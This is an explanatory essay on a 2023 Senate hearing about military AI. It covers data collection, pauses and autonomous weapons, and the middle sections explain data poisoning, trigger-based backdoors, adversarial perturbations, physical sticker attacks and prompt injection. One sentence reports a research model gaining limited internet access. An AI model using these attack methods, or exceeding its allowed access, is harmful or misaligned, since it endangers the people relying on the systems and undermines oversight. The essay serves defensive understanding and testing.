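In his written statement, Lospinoso called for "pristine" data from every weapon system and said that the DoD could use its algorithms only after it had that data. Sankar objected to that order. Matheny had just compared AI to a stool with data, algorithms and computing power as its legs, and Sankar added that nobody should build one leg first. In Project Maven, he said, the algorithms showed people that their data was garbage. He had also repeatedly seen seemingly useless data become valuable once new software could use it. Lospinoso replied that he completely agreed, which is hard to reconcile with his written statement. Each man's preferred approach also suited his company, since Palantir sells software for using data and Shift5 sells equipment for collecting it.

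Sankar is right about cleaning and labeling. A weapon may produce thousands of different readings, and a team cannot know which ones are worth cleaning and labeling until it has tried to use them. If the DoD waited for perfect data, it would spend years preparing readings that no model needed.

Flight data is lost if it isn't recorded at the time. Recording it takes little storage on an older aircraft. A MIL-STD-1553 bus runs at one million bits per second, so it carries at most 450 megabytes an hour, and 1,000 hours of flight would fit on a half-terabyte drive. Video and newer networks produce far more data. The main expense on an old bus is probably installing certified equipment and moving the files, and recording fewer messages wouldn't make either much cheaper. The DoD could therefore record everything on these buses now and translate and label only what its first applications need.

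Sankar also doubted that a mandate to share all data would work by itself. He said people will share only if they trust the system to control who sees their data and for what purpose. His concern applies to Lospinoso's proposal to make weapon data "broadly available across the Department".

### Data as a lasting advantage over China

Lospinoso put data ahead of algorithms because he thought that guarding a model gains only time, since researchers publish their methods. He told the senators that the lasting advantage is data, the one component of AI "that our adversaries won't have".

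Spies can steal data as well as models. A central store of recordings and interface documents would be an especially attractive target, because it would contain much of what an attacker needs to forge messages on a bus. Lospinoso's plan to share the data widely would therefore weaken the obscurity that now protects weapons, unless the DoD controlled access as tightly as Sankar wanted.

Lospinoso also worried that China was ahead in data. He said he could think of few governments "more adept at collecting and retaining data" than the Chinese Communist Party, which gathers it on its own citizens and on people around the world. That is an advantage for surveillance, which Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri had asked him about, but records of people's purchases and movements will not help the Chinese military predict when a fuel pump will fail.

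Matheny thought the United States was ahead on military data. He said its forces, which operate around the world, collect more relevant data from more platforms than any other country's, but do not make full use of it. He attributed part of this view to the DoD's Director of Net Assessment, whose office studies long-term military competition. No witness offered evidence of how much data the Chinese military collects from its own weapons.

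The advantage is also narrower than Lospinoso suggested. Recordings from F-16 engines are mainly useful for maintaining F-16s, and China loses little by not having them. Data on Chinese radars and ships would matter more in a war, but it goes out of date when China changes its equipment, so the lead lasts only if American forces keep collecting it.

Manchin asked whether data is arguably more important than the algorithm. Matheny answered that both matter, along with computing power and talent, and that the country needs to invest in all four. His answer is more convincing than Lospinoso's ranking. A large archive has little use without people and computers to learn from it, and a rival with better models could get more out of less data. A temporary lead can also be decisive if a war starts while it lasts.

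Even so, Lospinoso's proposal does not depend on data being the most important of the four. Private companies were already investing heavily in AI in 2023, and Matheny advised the government to concentrate on what only it can do. The proposal fits that advice because private investors cannot order recorders for Air Force jets.

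## Attacks on AI models, a pause in development and lethal decisions

AI also gives attackers a new target. Lospinoso told the senators about two kinds of attack on AI models: data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data a model learns from, and adversarial attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model. Neither is in his written statement, *Testimony by Dr. Josh Lospinoso*. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, they came up when Manchin asked what Congress could learn from its slowness to regulate the internet. Lospinoso answered that the internet's builders had made it work first and thought about security later, and that the country now spends hundreds of billions of dollars on the consequences. He wanted AI developers to secure their models before deploying them widely.

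In the Associated Press interview, *‘Adversarial AI’ a threat to military systems, Shift5′s Lospinoso says*, Bajak gave a different pair of principal threats, telling Lospinoso that his testimony had described theft and data poisoning. Lospinoso did not correct him in the published version, which had been edited for length. At the hearing, Matheny gave the warnings about theft. He feared that an enemy would use a model stolen from the United States to develop cyber or biological weapons. Lospinoso came closest to such a warning when he said that guarding a model only gains time.

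### Poisoning the training data

Suppose the training records for the model that predicts fuel pump failures include 200 flights with a certain dip in fuel pressure, and the pump failed soon after 180 of them. The model learns that the dip means a 90 percent chance of failure, and it flags the pump for replacement. An attacker who can edit the maintenance records changes 150 of those failures to "no fault found". The records now show 30 failures in 200 flights, so a model trained on them learns a risk of 15 percent and gives no warning. The attack requires no change to the model's code, and the model will even do well on a test that uses records from the same altered set.

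A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, an attacker could add training photos of tanks with a painted mark, all labeled as trucks. The model would still recognize ordinary tanks and pass its tests, since the testers have no photos of the mark, but it would mistake enemy tanks painted with the mark for trucks.

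Poisoning can also affect the intrusion detectors that Lospinoso recommended. A detector that learns normal behavior from recordings may learn to treat malicious activity as normal if malicious software was already active on the data bus during recording. Rules that an engineer writes from the design documents don't have this weakness.

Lospinoso told Bajak that poisoning was not happening broadly, and gave Microsoft's chatbot Tay as one of the best-known cases. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist abuse. Lospinoso said that Tay learned from its conversations and that malicious users had conspired to feed it offensive language. Tay is only partly a case of poisoning, because many of its worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed, which involves no learning. It is also a poor comparison for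 models that the DoD trains on its own records, because strangers cannot edit those records.

Much better evidence came in 2025 from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and included documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, they made up about 0.00016 percent of the training text. This contradicts what many researchers had assumed, that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which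 would make models safer as their training sets grow.

The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and making a model produce gibberish is easier than making it give a soldier plausible bad advice. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which is fairly easy on the public internet, where commercial developers collect much of their text, and much harder in a closed archive of flight recordings. The DoD uses models trained on both kinds of data. For its own archives, the most useful precaution is probably to control who can change records and to keep a trusted copy for comparison. Lospinoso's plan to share weapon data widely is compatible with this if most users can read the data but not edit it.

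### Fooling a finished model

An adversarial attack exploits the way a model adds up many small clues. Suppose a simple program looks for rocket launchers in drone photos. It multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a learned weight and adds the results. A total above zero means "launcher". Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and one photo of a launcher scores 1.5.

An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.02, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening the others. Each change lowers the score by 0.0002, so 10,000 of them lower it by 2. The score falls to −0.5 and the program misses the launcher, though a person would hardly see a difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.02. Modern image models are far more complicated, but they have a similar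 weakness.

An enemy usually cannot edit the photos inside an American drone, so it would have to paint or cover the launcher itself with a pattern that works from many angles and distances and in different light. In his main example, also a physical change, Lospinoso told the senators that a few dots on a stop sign could make it look like a green light to a self-driving car.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, a 2018 paper by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and an image classifier read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. The stickers worked on every image taken in the laboratory and on 84.8 percent of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The classifier could not have reported a green light because it could identify only road signs. The researchers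 had trained this classifier themselves and designed the stickers with full knowledge of how it worked. They had not fooled a commercial self-driving car. Lospinoso got the details wrong, but a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit could be just as dangerous.

The importance of such tricks in war was already in dispute when he testified. In 2022, researchers at RAND, which Matheny leads, concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to the DoD than academic work implied. The attacker needs to know a lot about the model, and there is almost always a cheaper way to get the same result. An army can hide a launcher from a camera by putting it under a net or in a barn. They also said that combining different sensors reduces the risk further, since a pattern that fools a camera is unlikely to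 fool a radar as well.

Their conclusion is still reasonable for vehicles seen from the air, but it is less reassuring for AI in general than it was in 2022. Developers now build many products on models that anyone can download, so an attacker can get either the target itself or something close to it. Language models have also made the attack much easier. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads the text may follow them. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, because language models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they read. An AI assistant that summarizes captured documents for an intelligence officer would be exposed to such attacks.

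The DoD has begun to test for these weaknesses. In 2025, its research agency DARPA started a program called SABER to build a team that attacks the military's own battlefield AI, using methods such as poisoned data and physical patterns. DARPA said nobody was routinely testing deployed systems this way, so their real vulnerability was unknown. This supports Lospinoso's complaint that security comes late. Sankar had recommended such testing at the hearing, arguing that developers learn as much from trying to break a model as from trying to protect it.

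### Using the same attacks against China

When Rounds asked whether the United States could match China's ability to track its own citizens, Lospinoso answered that the technology was within reach, but he ruled it out on grounds of ethics and freedom. He then suggested that the country look for ways to "subvert adversary AI", and said that "sometimes the best defense is a good offense". He thought data poisoning and adversarial attacks might degrade China's social scoring and its intelligence apparatus.

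Matheny made a broader proposal for federal research into breaking other countries' models to slow their progress. Besides the two attacks Lospinoso had named, he listed model inversion, which recovers information about a model's training data from the model.

Neither man discussed the drawbacks, which are serious in the case of surveillance. A face recognition system that works badly may match an innocent person to a wanted one, and the Chinese police may act on the match. Poisoning is also hard to confine to its target. Chinese and American developers both train language models on the public internet, so documents planted there to damage a Chinese model could end up in an American model's training data. American companies have also adopted many Chinese models, and would inherit any backdoor the attack created.

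An attack on a particular military system, such as the software that identifies ships for a Chinese missile, avoids most of these problems. But it would need secret access to the model or detailed knowledge of it, and it might work only until the other side noticed and retrained the model. Breaking a Chinese model also would not protect an American one. The defensive benefit comes from learning how the attacks work, which the DoD can do by testing its own systems.

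### A pause, regulation and rushed products

The public letter that Rounds brought up had asked developers to stop work on AI systems for six months and use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn*. All three witnesses opposed the idea. Sankar asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days". Lospinoso called a pause "impracticable" because America's adversaries would keep developing AI. He said the country would fall behind in cybersecurity and military uses of AI and give up its leadership on ethics and norms.

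Later in the hearing, he said there was "a need for regulation, unfortunately", because it is very hard to build technical controls that stop people from misusing AI in the ways Matheny feared, such as developing weapons. A few weeks afterward, he told Bajak that products rushed to market often get hacked or do unintended damage. He expected development to accelerate and worried that "we might not pause enough" to do it securely.

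These positions are consistent if he objected to stopping research but accepted delays before a product's release. He probably meant this, since he had asked the senators to deal with the security problems before AI was deployed broadly. But his argument about rivals also counts against regulation. A rule that slows American companies and does not bind Chinese ones reduces the American lead, just as a pause would. To defend regulation while rejecting a pause, he would have had to say how much delay better security justifies, but he did not, and he proposed no particular rule.

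Matheny warned that AI models could be stolen. If China can steal American models, faster American development also speeds up China's. For this reason, Matheny thought the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to improve their security. Lospinoso was in a weak position to disagree, because he believed that algorithms leak sooner or later. A country gains less from building algorithms first if they leak easily.

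Matheny still opposed an international pause, mainly because he considered a verifiable agreement "close to impossible". From the outside, a data center training a forbidden model looks much like one doing permitted work. Each side would suspect the other of cheating and have reason to cheat first.

Some of Matheny's own proposals would make verification easier. In his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) proposed requiring American companies to report any computing cluster of more than about 1,000 AI chips and any model with more than 100 billion parameters. He also wanted research into controls inside the chips that would prevent anyone from developing large models without security safeguards. China would have to accept something similar before either measure could support a treaty, but the proposals show that the difficulty of verification depends partly on what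 governments choose to build.

By 2026, many people inside the industry wanted to build such tools. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter.

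In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like Lospinoso, Amodei wants regulation and opposes a general pause, but he specifies the delay's length and purpose. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford audits more easily than new competitors.

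One company has also shown that a short pause is possible. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause was for better security, as Matheny had in mind, but it does little to show whether China would join a longer one.

The senators also worried about jobs. Lospinoso answered with the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which new technology puts people out of work for a time and then makes the economy more productive. He wanted policies to retrain workers and ease the transition. Senator Peters pointed out that the industrial revolution took about 150 years, a period that included world wars and the rise of communism and fascism, while AI might bring similar change in less than a decade. This is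 a strong objection, because retraining fails if the new jobs soon disappear too. Lospinoso did not respond to it at the hearing, but he told Bajak that "economic dislocations are coming" and that some had perhaps already begun.

### Lethal decisions

Lospinoso was most emphatic about weapons that choose their own targets. In SecurityWeek's version of the interview, he said he "categorically" did not think AI algorithms or the data behind them were ready to make decisions for a lethal weapon, adding, "We are just so far from that." Weeks earlier, he had told Rounds that other countries would develop autonomous weapons and the United States had to keep investing in research on them while developing norms for their use.

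Studying a weapon before it is ready for use is not contradictory, and the research could show where it fails. Lospinoso had reason to expect failures. He told the senators that models are brittle, meaning they can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions, and that he hoped people would remain in aircraft for a considerable time. But he gave no test that an autonomous weapon would have to pass. Without one, competition with China could push the DoD to use a weapon that still fails too often.

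Lospinoso was less careful about what other countries had already done. Rounds said that in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target, had picked targets with no human involved. Lospinoso called this "exactly accurate", but the public evidence is weaker than that. Azerbaijan's best-known loitering munition, the Israeli Harop, can home in on radar signals by itself or send video to an operator, who chooses the target and can call off the attack. Public accounts of the war do not establish how often, if ever, Azerbaijan used it without an operator choosing the target.

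Some weapons have made narrow lethal decisions for decades without modern AI. The Phalanx gun on American warships can fire automatically at an incoming missile, using fixed criteria such as speed and direction. The DoD's policy, updated three months before the hearing, did not ban autonomous weapons but required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a senior review of most new types. Lospinoso's objection makes most sense for harder choices, such as deciding whether someone is a fighter or a farmer.

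Military practice has moved toward more autonomy since then, often in small steps. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, described a common solution in which the pilot selects a target and software on the drone steers the final approach. She reported that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A person still makes the lethal decision but can no longer reverse it if the link fails in the last seconds.

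The American military is also rushing to adopt AI. Abou-Elias and Hartung wrote in *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”*, a critical article published in The Nation in April 2026, that the Pentagon was accelerating its use of AI in all its mission areas during the conflict with Iran. DefenseScoop reported in December that the department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts, and wants it to begin operating by October 2027. When Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web, a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

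On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Lospinoso had argued that a country needs to develop these weapons to have a say in the norms for them. American research may have given the United States more influence in Geneva, but its government used that influence to seek a slower and weaker process.

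Lospinoso has said little in public about AI policy since 2023. His most relevant later remarks are in an episode of the defense podcast Building the Base, probably from 2025. He said it was hard to argue against AI, autonomy and cheap drones as directions for the DoD, but he asked its leaders not to overlook older weapons, which he said receive about 98 percent of the defense budget. That figure cannot be literally right, since military pay and benefits alone take roughly a fifth. He did not return to lethal decisions. He talked about the company and its customers in the statements Shift5 released when it raised money in September 2025 and when he stepped down in January 2026.
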